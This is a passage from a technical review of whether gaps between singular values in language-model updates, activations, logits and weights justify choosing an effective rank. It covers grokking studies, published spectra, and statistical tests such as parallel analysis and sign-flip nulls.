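With s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and both singular values starting at 0.001, the gap ratio starts at 1. At time 2 the singular values are about 1.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 23. By time 5 the second value is close to its target, and the ratio is 2.1. The gap rises and falls without any noise or weight decay, and its peak is much larger than the final ratio of 2. The task has two directions throughout, so a rank of 1 at time 2 would describe how far learning has progressed.

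The singular values of the learned map differ from those of an update matrix, whose rows are the parameter updates at successive checkpoints in a window of training. If a model were learning two patterns and both changed in the same proportion at every checkpoint, every row would point the same way and the matrix would have rank 1. The rank of an update matrix therefore reflects the number of distinct time courses in the window, which can be much smaller than the number of things the model is learning.

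### Gaps and grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has fitted its training data. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* studies it in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, on balanced brackets, and on SCAN, which involves translating commands into actions. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, but only 1 of the 24 without it did. In the runs that grokked, the gaps between singular values of the parameter updates changed before or around the time of the improvement.

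The difference between the second and third eigenvalues, σ2² − σ3², fell between early training and grokking by an average factor of 40 for single arithmetic tasks, 33 for brackets and 43 for SCAN. Unlike a ratio, this difference depends on the overall size of the updates. Making every update 6.3 times smaller would reduce it by a factor of about 40 and leave all the gap ratios unchanged.

The figures of 24 and 1 count the runs that grokked. They mainly show that weight decay matters for grokking in these tasks, and they don't measure how well a gap predicts grokking. In the runs without weight decay on brackets and SCAN, σ2² − σ3² also declined, but more gradually.

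*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), which appeared a month later, included better controls. It added two harder arithmetic tasks that models don't grok within the allotted training, even with weight decay. The difference fell sharply in all 12 grokking runs but in only one of the six runs on these tasks with weight decay. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, though smaller updates still might.

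Xu's theory paper describes the exception as a run without weight decay that grokked late, but Xu's April paper lists it among the runs with weight decay that didn't grok. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports no grokking in any of the 24 runs without weight decay.

A large ratio also doesn't indicate successful learning. Early in training on modular arithmetic, the largest ratio averaged 1.40 in runs with weight decay and 2.58 in runs without it, which were memorising. Xu attributes the higher ratio to gradients that keep pointing in similar directions.

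Gaps in the weights opened at a different time from gaps in the updates, mostly after the model had learned the task. On the brackets task, σ1/σ2 of the attention query matrix rose from between 1.09 and 1.19 at grokking to between 1,756 and 3,187 by the end of training. On SCAN, the ratio rose from at most 1.11 to between 6 and 12.

Xu attributes this late growth to weight decay. He split each update into its gradient and weight decay parts. Before grokking, the gradient accounted for 98% of the squared movement along the leading direction for brackets and 89% for SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5% and 0.2%, respectively. But for brackets it was back at 87% late in training, so weight decay did not remain the main contributor there.

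Training the bracket model further after grokking gave 97.3% accuracy without weight decay and 98.2% with it. Further compression therefore contributes little to performance, and a large gap in the final weights may reflect the optimiser more than the task.

The same study found that removing the two leading update directions from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.58 on average, while removing two random directions changed almost nothing. This comparison is less informative than it looks because it doesn't control for how much of the weights is removed. Weight decay moves the parameters straight towards zero, so a direction dominated by it probably lies close to the weight vector, and removing it would delete much of the weights. Two random directions out of 131,072 contain only about 0.0015% of the weights' squared length.

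The gap seems to separate directions with different functions in some tasks but not others. In models trained on modular addition, Xu shifted the parameters slightly along each leading direction and recorded which inputs were most affected. For these directions, the effect varied with the sum of the two inputs as a wave with one dominant frequency, while directions below the gap showed no such clear pattern. In the bracket task, the effects of directions above and below the gap followed the same wave across nesting depths, and the directions differed mainly in how far the parameters moved along them.

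## Whether activations and weights of trained models show a gap

Parameter updates sometimes have a modest gap. The architecture guarantees a very large gap at the maximum possible rank, but choosing an effective rank for a trained model requires a gap below that maximum. Six studies describe the spectra of trained models in enough detail to look for one. They measured or chose ranks using thresholds, summary measures and comparisons with random matrices, and none cut the spectrum at the largest gap ratio.

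### Final-layer activations

Li and colleagues tracked the final-layer activations of Pythia and OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, through training. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix roughly follow a power law, with the ith eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α), so the singular values of the activations fall roughly as i^(−α/2).

They describe each spectrum with the exponent α and an entropy measure computed from the eigenvalues, neither of which marks a place to cut.

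A power-law fit would probably reveal a large gap, but it can hide a small one. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/4,096, the singular values fall by a factor of 64 overall. An extra drop by a factor of 1.3 at position 50 would barely change the fitted line.

The spectrum changes shape during training. The activations first collapse onto a few dominant directions while the learning rate is rising. The entropy measure then grows two- to threefold before falling again. In later training of a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, this measure rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

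Li and colleagues reproduced the late fall in the entropy measure in a simplified linear model, where stronger directions grow faster than weaker ones. If every direction grew by the same percentage, the gap ratios and the entropy measure would not change, so the fall means that stronger directions must be growing by a larger percentage. This could eventually open a gap, but a steeper power law would also lower the measure.

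An ablation by Li and colleagues shows why a cut near the top would be risky even if there were a gap. They kept or removed the leading directions and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options.

| Model | All directions | Only the top 10 | Without the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.849 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.893 | 0.327 |
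| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.966 | 0.308 |

Random guessing would give 0.25, so the ten strongest directions are useless on their own for this task. The models do almost equally well without them. This single benchmark is clear evidence that the directions with the most variance need not hold the information a task requires.

### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have an entropy rank of about 60% of the model's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Those figures describe Llama-3.1-8B well, but other models vary more. The table gives entropy ranks for the middle layers of four models on SlimPajama, a large English dataset, with percentages of the width in brackets.

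| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has a lower entropy rank than the attention output. The same is true of Qwen3-8B on computer code, so the attention output doesn't always have the lower entropy rank.

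Wang and colleagues describe the singular values of attention outputs as decaying rapidly, but they don't describe a gap. Their results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B give four different numbers of directions for the same kind of matrix:

- About 3,060 singular values are above 1% of the largest.
- The entropy rank is 2,523.
- The first 1,600 or so directions are enough to recover 99% of the loss in prediction quality caused by setting the attention output to zero.
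- For a practical application, they used the first 768 directions.

Wang and colleagues applied this to training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features are "dead": they never activate. Wang and colleagues suspected that randomly initialised features often point in directions that the activations hardly use, so they initialised the features within the leading 768 directions. The average number of dead features, out of 32,768, fell from 16,144 to 4. An existing method, which adds a term to the training loss, left 55.

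The same size of 768 worked less well at layer 7, leaving 5,308 dead features compared with 98 for the existing method. A subspace can therefore be useful without a gap in the singular values at its cutoff, but its size may need adjusting for each layer.

Entropy rank doesn't fully predict the number of dead features either. In one set of autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the share of dead features was 6.7% at layer 7, 45.7% at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the entropy ranks at those layers were all between 3,611 and 3,664.

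### A cliff or a steep slope

Venkatesh and Kurapath come closest to describing a gap. Using a threshold of 0.01 on the covariance eigenvalues, they found the 57 to 63 directions noted above for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 139, 127 and 116 out of 2,048 at three successive depths of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They call the drop in eigenvalues a "sharp cliff" but report no ratio between neighbouring values.

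A smoothly decaying spectrum can also appear to drop sharply. Suppose the ith eigenvalue is 36/i². The first is 36, the tenth is 0.36 and the 59th is just above 0.01. On a plot with a linear vertical axis, every eigenvalue after the tenth lies in the bottom 1% of the range. The threshold of 0.01 gives a count of 59, even though the 59th singular value is less than 2% larger than the 60th.

Changing the threshold would help to distinguish a gap from a steep slope. In this example, a threshold of 0.1 gives 18 directions and a threshold of 0.001 gives 189. If there were a gap by a factor of 100 around 0.01, thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 would all give about 59. Without such a check or the full list of eigenvalues, the published counts are compatible with either.

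The number of singular values above a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the activations, so the difference between the Llama and Qwen counts may partly reflect how large each model's activations are. Elsewhere in the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath define effective rank with a threshold of 1% of the largest value, which would give 9 in the 36/i² example. They apply this definition to another matrix, which describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activations. They acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the unused directions of the two matrices are the same.

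Their own logit measurements make it unlikely that the directions below the threshold have no effect. They added a random vector orthogonal to a steering vector and of the same length. It moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. On average, about 94% of a random vector's squared length lies in directions below the threshold in Qwen, and almost 99% in Llama. If those directions had no effect, the small remainder would have to produce nearly all of this movement.

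### Directions that carry a task

Some researchers isolate the directions relevant to a task by decomposing a matrix that links activations to the correct answers. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. The prompts for Llama-3-8B covered 34 relations, such as a country and its capital, with 12 examples per prompt.

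Let H hold the activations at layer 30, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold the output vectors for the first token of each correct answer. They decomposed

C = HᵀY/n,

where n is the number of prompts. A direction has a large singular value in C if the activations along it vary with the answer. They used the variance rank with a 98% threshold, which gave 68 to 73 out of 4,096.

The count was fairly stable. It fell from 69 to 61 as Tang and colleagues used more data to estimate C, then settled at 61 or 62. It stayed between 68 and 74 when they varied the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12. They describe the spectrum as sharply concentrated, but caution that there may be no single true rank and that the number depends on the 98% threshold.

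A smooth spectrum that keeps its shape also gives the same count every time, so this stability doesn't require a gap. If the singular values of a matrix with 4,096 directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a 98% threshold always gives a count of 30. A 95% threshold gives 12, and a 99% threshold gives 60.

The choice of questions can also limit the rank of C. Two prompts whose answers start with the same token have identical rows in Y, so the rank can't exceed the number of distinct first tokens. A small set of possible answers would give a low rank whatever the model had learned. Comparing the chosen rank with this limit would show whether the low rank is evidence about the model.

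An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives better evidence that the subspace matters. They copied part of the activation from a clean prompt into a run with a corrupted prompt, for example one with shuffled answers. Accuracy was 66.0% with the clean prompt and 40.0% with the corrupted one. Copying only the 73 chosen directions raised the corrupted-prompt accuracy to 60.5%, while copying the other 4,023 left it at 40.0%. They also tried to switch the model from one relation to another, which succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace and 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size.

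The subspace chosen with the 98% threshold is compact and useful, but the remaining directions also carry task information. In another experiment, they took the change in activation caused by adding examples to the prompt and inserted only the part outside the subspace into a run without examples. Accuracy was 39% when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from 12.

### Logits over many continuations

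*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* studies matrices of logits in which each row stands for the beginning of a text, and each column for a continuation together with a possible next token. The model's width does not limit the rank of these matrices. The experiments use up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

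For OLMo-7B on Wikipedia text, the ith singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). The exponent stays almost the same for smaller parts of the matrix, and the singular values depart from the power law only near the maximum possible rank. In an untrained OLMo-1B, the exponent is about 0.374. The singular values of the trained models therefore decline more steeply, but still smoothly.

The rank can vary even when the exponent is constant. The next table gives the number of directions needed to hold 50% or 90% of the summed squared singular values, assuming that the power law with exponent 0.536 holds exactly.

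| Number of rows | Directions for 50% | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | about 380 |
| 10,000 | 32 | about 2,600 |
| No limit | about 8,600 | about 40 trillion |

The exponent is only just above 1/2, so the finite rank that is enough for a matrix of unlimited size can be far too large to use. Small errors in the exponent can also greatly change the last row.

The study also measures how much a low-rank approximation changes the predicted probabilities. This error also falls roughly as a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, so it doesn't suggest a natural choice of rank either.

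The leading directions are still meaningful. The researchers replaced the real continuations with shuffled tokens and compared the leading subspaces of the two matrices at several ranks. The subspaces overlapped much more than random ones would, so a set of directions can be reproducible even without a gap between singular values after it.

### Weight matrices

A random weight matrix gives a useful baseline because training usually starts from random weights. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of trained weights in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the noise bulk that random entries would produce.

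The bulk of singular values from noise starts near zero in a square matrix but well above zero in a matrix much longer than it is wide, where learned singular values can therefore stand out either above or below the bulk.

The query matrices, which help determine the attention weights, have large outliers above the bulk in all three models. One of BERT's MLP matrices has outliers both above and below the bulk. The attention-output matrices are closest to random, and in the tenth block of Pythia and Llama they have no significant outliers. Staats and colleagues don't give ratios between the outliers and the edge of the bulk, so the size of any gap is unclear.

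They then checked whether the outliers are related to the model's activations. For each singular direction of a weight matrix, they took its dot product with the most similar principal direction of the activations entering that layer. In the BERT matrix, this dot product exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the middle. For unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the largest dot product would typically be about 0.12. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest singular values aligned only late in training.

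Staats and colleagues found that removing singular values harmed BERT and Pythia most when the values lay outside the noise bulk. Removing small singular values raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Removing the smallest values did much more harm after fine-tuning for a specific task than before it.

One possible reason is that the effect of a direction depends on the input as well as the weights. A direction with a singular value of 0.3 contributes more than one with a singular value of 1.5 if the activations have a standard deviation of 20 along the first and 1 along the second. The overlap measure can't confirm this explanation, because it includes weak principal directions of the activations as well as strong ones.

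Outliers at both ends are a problem for any rule that keeps the first k directions. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3, 2.4 and 2, then a bulk from 1.5 to 0.5, then 0.3 and 0.1. The largest ratio is between the last two values, so the ratio rule keeps every direction but the last. If the search excludes the end of the list, the rule keeps only the first three directions and discards the small outliers along with the bulk.

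The near-random attention-output matrices may also help explain the low entropy rank of attention outputs. A large square random matrix has an entropy rank of about 80% of its width, because many of its singular values are small. A random matrix with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B's last MLP matrix, 14,336 × 4,096, has an entropy rank of about 96%. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the outputs would have these entropy ranks. Part of the difference that Wang and colleagues found between attention and MLP outputs could therefore come from the shapes of the matrices. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, which may account for some of the further reduction to about 60% for attention outputs and 90% for MLP outputs.

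### The published spectra compared

In the table, "no" means the researchers describe a power law or a spectrum close to random, though either could still contain a small drop that went unnoticed. "Not reported" means the published description doesn't establish whether a gap exists below the rank ceiling.

| Matrix | Models | Shape of the spectrum | How the researchers measured or chose the rank | Gap |
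|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | OLMo-2, Pythia | power law | entropy measure and decay exponent | no |
| Attention outputs | Llama-3.1-8B and others | rapid decline | entropy rank; 768 directions for autoencoders | not reported |
| MLP outputs and residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B and others | usually a slower decline | entropy rank | not reported |
| Activations for 200 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | "sharp cliff", with no ratio given | eigenvalues above 0.01 | not reported |
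| Activations linked to correct answers | Llama-3-8B | sharply concentrated | 98% of summed squares | not reported |
| Logits over many continuations | OLMo-7B | power law with exponent 0.536 | a range of ranks, from 5 to 500 | no |
| Query weights | BERT, Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B | noise bulk with large outliers | comparison with a random matrix | not reported |
| MLP weights | BERT, Pythia-410M | noise bulk with outliers at both ends | comparison with a random matrix | not reported |
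| Attention-output weights, tenth block | Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B | close to random | comparison with a random matrix | no |

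## When the largest ratio is not a meaningful cutoff

Any list of positive numbers has a largest ratio between neighbours, so the ratio rule returns a rank for every matrix, including one filled with random numbers. That rank may reflect only the general shape of the spectrum, a few tiny values at the end, one very large value at the start, or chance. The full list of ratios shows most of these problems.

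### Smooth decay

The ratio rule places the cutoff at the steepest drop on a logarithmic plot of the singular values, so when the plot is a smooth curve, the cutoff depends only on how the curve bends.

If the singular values follow a power law, σk = k^(−a), the ratio between consecutive values is largest at position 1, so the rule returns a rank of 1 however many directions the matrix has. That first ratio equals 2^a, which would be about 1.45 for the OLMo-7B logits over many continuations.

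If the singular values decay exponentially, as σk = e^(−bk), the ratio σk/σk+1 is e^b at every position, so sampling error determines which estimated ratio is largest. Suppose every true ratio is 1.05 and each estimated ratio has a standard error of about 1%, as it would with 10,000 independent Gaussian rows. The largest of 99 estimated ratios will be about 1.076, and its position will probably change in a new sample.

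If the decline gets steeper along the list, as in σk = e^(−bk²), the ratios keep rising and the rule returns kmax.

These three cases look different in the list of ratios. For a power law, the ratio is largest at position 1 and then declines steadily. For a steepening curve, the ratios rise steadily up to kmax. For exponential decay, many ratios are almost as large as the largest.

Comparing each ratio with its neighbours instead of with the whole list avoids this problem. For a power law, dividing ln(σk/σk+1) by ln((k + 1)/k) gives the exponent a at every position. In the earlier example, a was 0.5 and the spectrum fell by an extra factor of 1.3 after position 50, a drop that the largest ratio did not identify. The local exponent is about 14 at that position and 0.5 everywhere else. With 10,000 rows its standard error there is roughly 0.5, so the break is obvious. An extra drop of only 1%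 would raise the local exponent from 0.5 to 1.0, which could easily happen by chance.

### Tiny values at the end

A ratio can be large simply because its denominator is close to zero. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* gives an example from the small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which the last two of ten singular values are 0.28 and 0.14. Their ratio of 2.0 exceeds the ratios between the strong directions, and ratios like this produced false ranks of 8 and 9.

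To prevent this, Xu multiplies each ratio by the share of the total that σk holds:

score(k) = (σk / Σσi) · (σk / σk+1)

The rule then picks the highest-scoring k for which σk+1 is at least a small fraction ε of σ1. Since Σσi is the same for every k, the choice depends only on σk²/σk+1.

On the eight-value example (10, 8, 6, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.02), the score is 1.31 at k = 3 and 0.89 at k = 7, so the weighted rule returns 3 even without the floor ε. The floor is still necessary in general, because k = 7 would have the highest score if the last value were below about 0.0136 instead of 0.02.

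The weighted rule returned a rank of 1 in 9 of Xu's 12 grokking runs, while the plain rule did so in 4. Xu counts this as an improvement, but there is no independent evidence that the true rank was 1. The weighting also favours early positions, so when the singular values decay exponentially and all the plain ratios are equal, the weighted rule always returns 1.

Xu's table lists ranks of 8, 9 and 9 for the other three runs. The weighted rule can return 9 only if σ9/σ10 is larger than σ1/σ9, so the last drop must be larger than the whole decline before it. If the table does show weighted ranks, those spectra were fairly flat until one or two weak values at the end, and a rank of 8 or 9 isn't clearly wrong.

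Pure noise can also produce large ratios between the last few singular values when a matrix has about as many rows as columns. Singular values can't be negative, and in a square random matrix the smallest ones are spaced roughly evenly just above zero, so the second smallest is typically several times the smallest. *Random matrices* (2009) studies the distribution of these values and calls this end of the spectrum the "hard edge". According to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis and Quantitative Universality for the Smallest Singular Value* (2022), Edelman obtained the first result on the smallest singular value, for Gaussian matrices, in 1988.

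The largest singular values are much closer together, in relative terms, than the smallest. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian noise, the largest typically exceeds the second largest by only about 0.25%. With no limit on k, the ratio rule would therefore almost always return a rank close to 4,095.

A false gap of this kind lies near the end of the list, and it usually moves or shrinks when the matrix gets more rows. A sensible kmax excludes it. Another option is to add a constant to the eigenvalues before dividing, so that two values near zero give a ratio near 1. *Dimensionality determination* (2016) uses such a constant, called a ridge, to stabilise ratios in the tail. In its simplest form the ratio becomes

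(λk + c) / (λk+1 + c).

In the example, any c between about 0.014 and 2,204 gives a rank of 3. The rule still picks the last drop if c is smaller, and if c is larger, it behaves like the difference rule on eigenvalues and returns 1. The range is this wide only because the drop from 6 to 1 is so large.

### One dominant direction

Now put a value of 200 in front of the example:

200, 10, 8, 6, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.02

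If we again leave out the last value, the rule returns 1, as it did for the uncentred matrix. The ratio at position 1 is 20, and the drop from 6 to 1 is now at position 4.

A floor set at 1% of the largest value makes this worse, because it rises from 0.1 to 2 and excludes the singular value of 1 and everything after it. The search then omits the ratio of 6, so lowering kmax or removing the first ratio can't fix the problem. Xu's weighting, σk²/σk+1, doesn't help either, since it is 4,000 at position 1 and 36 at position 4.

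This problem is easy to recognise because the first direction holds 99.5% of the sum of squared singular values, and the stable rank is about 1.005. In a language model, the usual causes are an unsubtracted mean, a token with a very long vector, and a single coordinate with a large variance.

Once the cause is clear, the best remedy is to report the dominant direction separately, remove it, and apply the rule to the rest. In the example, this gives three more directions, four in total. The floor should also be based on the actual rounding error instead of a fixed share of σ1. One way to measure that error is to run the model in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and compute the largest singular value of the difference between the two activation matrices.

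However, removing directions and searching again doesn't include a rule for when to stop. After those four are removed, the remaining values are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the rule returns 3 even though the largest ratio is only 1.14. Each new pass therefore needs a test of whether its largest ratio is higher than chance would produce.

### Several gaps of similar size

Some spectra have more than one reasonable cutoff. Consider

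50, 45, 15, 14, 4.7, 4.4, 4.2.

The ratio is 3.00 at position 2 and 2.98 at position 4. With 10,000 independent Gaussian rows, this difference is well within sampling error. In a new sample, position 4 would have the largest ratio about 30% of the time. The chosen rank would then double from 2 to 4, although the underlying spectrum was the same.

The largest ratio may not be a meaningful cutoff if the second-largest is within a few standard errors of it. This may have happened with Xu's GPT-2 updates, where the rule gave its most common rank in only 21 of 41 windows, although changes in the spectrum during training could also explain the variation.

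One remedy is to set a threshold and take the position of the last ratio above it as the rank, as Li, Wang and Yao do. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 gives a rank of 4, and sampling error would hardly ever change that. *Dimensionality determination* applies its threshold in a second step, which compares neighbouring ratios and returns the last position that passes.

Two directions are dominant, and four are clearly separated from the rest. The threshold doesn't determine whether a rank of two or four is more useful, so an analysis that reports only one should explain which group it counts.

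### Signals hidden in the noise

A real direction also produces no gap if it is too weak to exceed the detection threshold described earlier. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) proves that such a threshold exists for the extreme eigenvalues of many kinds of random matrix. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) gives the corresponding result for singular values.

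Take an n × d matrix whose noise entries are independent with standard deviation ν. A signal with singular value θ produces a separate value only if

θ > ν(nd)^(1/4),

and the observed singular value is then about

√((θ² + nν²)(θ² + dν²)) / θ.

With 40,960 rows, 4,096 dimensions and ν = 1, the threshold is about 114, and noise alone produces singular values up to about √n + √d, or 266. The table shows the theory's predictions for signals of different strengths. The last column is the cosine between the first singular direction and the signal's true direction.

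| True singular value of the signal | Largest observed value | Ratio to the edge of the noise | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 266 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 120 | 267 | 1.001 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 274 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 370 | 1.39 | 0.97 |

A signal of 150 is well above the threshold, but its ratio of 1.03 would be easy to overlook. The estimated direction is also about 41° from the true one.

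Below the threshold, the first singular direction contains almost no information about the signal. *The price of ignorance* (2022) states this for symmetric matrices, where the leading eigenvector becomes uncorrelated with the signal as the matrix grows. Fan, Guo and Zheng prove for the correlation matrix that when a factor is too weak, no method based on the sample eigenvalues can reliably count the factors.

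This failure is not visible in the spectrum. The only remedy is to add rows, which may raise the rank. A signal whose variance is a fraction s of the noise variance becomes detectable once n exceeds d/s². At a width of d = 4,096, detecting a signal with 10% of the noise variance takes about 410,000 independent rows, and detecting one with 1% takes about 41 million.

Noise alone can also produce a gap. Suppose the data have 409,600 rows and 4,096 coordinates containing only noise, with a standard deviation of 5 in half the coordinates and 1 in the other half. The singular values form two groups, and the smallest value in the upper group is more than four times the largest in the lower one. The ratio rule returns a rank of 2,048, although there is no signal. Standardising the coordinates removes this gap.

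When the singular values of the noise form separate groups, a weak signal may appear in a gap between them. *When are the most informative components for inference also the principal components?* (2013) shows that a signal can be detected in such a gap even when it doesn't visibly affect the largest singular values. Keeping the first k directions would then retain a whole group of noise directions along with the signal.

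### Parallel analysis

A test against chance needs a null distribution, which describes the results we would expect if there were no structure. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, can build one by shuffling the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each column of the matrix.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately and compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix. Repeat this 19 times.
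3. Compare σ1 with the largest singular value of each shuffled matrix. If σ1 is larger than all 19, keep the first direction.
4. Do the same for σ2, σ3 and so on, and stop at the first value that fails.

If the real σ1 came from the same distribution as the 19 shuffled ones, it would have a 5% chance of being the largest of the 20. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes other versions that compare the real σ1 with the median or the 95th percentile of the shuffled values.

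Shuffling each column independently preserves its variance but breaks the correlations between columns. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that this destroys the low-rank signal while leaving the noise unchanged. The paper proves that the method reliably selects large components in certain factor models, but not smaller ones.

The example shows why smaller singular values can be missed. Suppose the matrix has eight columns with equal variance and a very large number of rows. Shuffling spreads the sum of the squared singular values, 202.94, evenly over eight directions, so every shuffled singular value is about √(202.94/8), or 5.0. The values 10, 8 and 6 exceed 5.0 and 1 does not, so the estimated rank is 3.

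Adding the dominant value of 200 and a ninth column raises the shuffled singular values to about 66.8, so only the 200 passes. Shuffling spreads the strong direction's variance over all the others, which raises the threshold that weaker directions have to meet. This effect is known as shadowing. In simulations in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), two versions of parallel analysis detected only one of two signals when one was much stronger, while the other methods compared detected both.

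Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which removes each detected direction before testing the next. Removing the 200 lowers the shuffled values to about 4.7, so the 10 passes. But removing the 10, 8 and 6 as well lowers them to about 0.57, so the 1 passes too. With enough rows, even very weak directions differ from chance. A deflated test can therefore show that a direction is real, but not that it is important. With ten million activations, the test would probably keep most of the spectrum.

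Language model activations need three further precautions:

- **Directions along single coordinates.** If the eight directions in the example were coordinate axes, the columns would already be uncorrelated. Shuffling would change nothing, and parallel analysis would typically return zero. It can't detect a direction that affects only one coordinate.
- **Related tokens.** Shuffling treats every row as independent. In the extreme case where each row appears ten times, the matrix with 40,960 rows from the previous table contains only 4,096 different ones. Noise then reaches about 405, but the shuffled matrices suggest 266. Using one token per document avoids most of this problem.
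- **Very long rows.** Shuffling scatters the entries of a long row across the whole matrix, so the large σ1 that this row causes looks like real structure. Randomly flipping the sign of each entry keeps every row's length the same, so the flipped matrices also have a large first singular value and the false signal no longer stands out.

### Why the choice of null matters

The largest gap ratio can be tested in the same way, by recording it for each random matrix, but the result depends heavily on how those matrices are generated.

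*Spectral Edge Dynamics* uses a null model in which all directions are equally strong and equally noisy. Under this model, for ten updates with 100 million parameters each, the largest ratio would stay below about 1.0006 in 95% of cases. Xu concludes that any ratio above 1.01 is significant at the one-in-a-million level, and that the ratio of 1.12 in GPT-2 is real with overwhelming significance.

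But rejecting this null shows only that the ten values are not all equal, and Xu's own measurements show how unrealistic the null is. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the eigenvalues after the gap was 0.688 in one window of the TinyStories run and between 0.26 and 0.50 in GPT-2, where the model with equal noise predicts about 0.001. The experimental paper's text puts the excess at 229 to 576 times the prediction, while one of its tables puts it at up to 693 times.

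The predicted coefficient of variation is √(W/p), where W is the number of updates and p the number of parameters. For TinyStories this is about 0.00025, so the mismatch is even larger than a comparison with 0.001 implies. The value 0.001 matches 4√(W/p), which is the width of the whole predicted range relative to the mean.

Suppose the seven GPT-2 eigenvalues after position 3 decline by the same factor at each step. A coefficient of variation of 0.26 then corresponds to a ratio of about 1.07 between consecutive singular values, and one of 0.50 to a ratio of about 1.14. The ratio σ3/σ4 averaged 1.08 and peaked at 1.12, so by this rough calculation it is no larger than we would expect between consecutive singular values further down the list.

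Xu's theory paper also recommends practical thresholds, which give a different result from its significance test. The threshold is 1.05 when the noise varies by less than 1%, 1.10 to 1.15 when it varies by about 5% to 20%, and 1.20 to 1.30 above that. If this variation means the same as in the experimental paper, GPT-2 belongs in the last group, and its σ3/σ4 would fall below the threshold while its largest ratios, which averaged 1.73, would exceed it.

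Xu attributes the extra variation to AdamW, which makes noise stronger in some parameters than in others. According to an estimate in the theory paper, though, this would spread the noise eigenvalues by only about 3%. The values after the gap probably also contain signal, or reflect updates of different lengths.

Sign flips would give a better null for this case. They preserve the size of every entry, and therefore the length of each update, but they make the updates almost perpendicular to one another. The singular values of a flipped matrix are therefore close to the lengths of the updates. If a gap comes only from differences in length, as in the earlier example with three longer updates, the flipped matrices will have it too, and the test will correctly not flag it. A gap much larger than those in the flipped matrices must come from updates that point in similar directions.

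### A null for smooth spectra

Shuffling and sign flips can't distinguish a gap from smooth decay. Both usually produce a fairly flat spectrum, so a power law with a first ratio of 1.41 would easily pass as significant. To test for a break in a declining spectrum, the random matrices need to decline in the same way. One can simulate them as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve, such as a power law, to the singular values up to kmax.
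2. For each k, subtract the logarithm of the ratio that the curve predicts from ln(σk/σk+1), and record the largest difference.
3. Generate random matrices of the same size, with independent Gaussian rows whose variances follow the fitted curve.
4. Fit a new curve to each random matrix and record its largest difference in the same way.
5. Compare the real result with the simulated ones.

If the largest difference in the real matrix exceeds the largest difference in each of 999 simulated matrices, the p-value is 0.001. The curve is refitted to each simulated matrix because a curve always fits the data used to estimate it a little too closely. Searching every position in the simulated matrices accounts for the analyst having done the same in the real one.

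The test depends on the choice of curve. If the true spectrum has a smooth bend that a power law can't fit, the largest difference may come from the bend rather than a gap. In that case the neighbouring ratios will also be above the curve, whereas a real gap raises only one ratio. The simulated rows are also independent and Gaussian, unlike activations, so a result that only just passes is weak evidence.

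## Testing the chosen rank, and what to report when there is no gap

A gap too large to arise by chance can still be a poor basis for choosing the rank, because another sample might not give the same directions, or the model's predictions might not depend on them.

### How far the leading directions can turn

Choosing rank k selects the subspace spanned by the first k singular directions. Any disturbance of the matrix, such as sampling error, turns this subspace. The smaller the gap between singular values k and k + 1, the further the subspace can turn.

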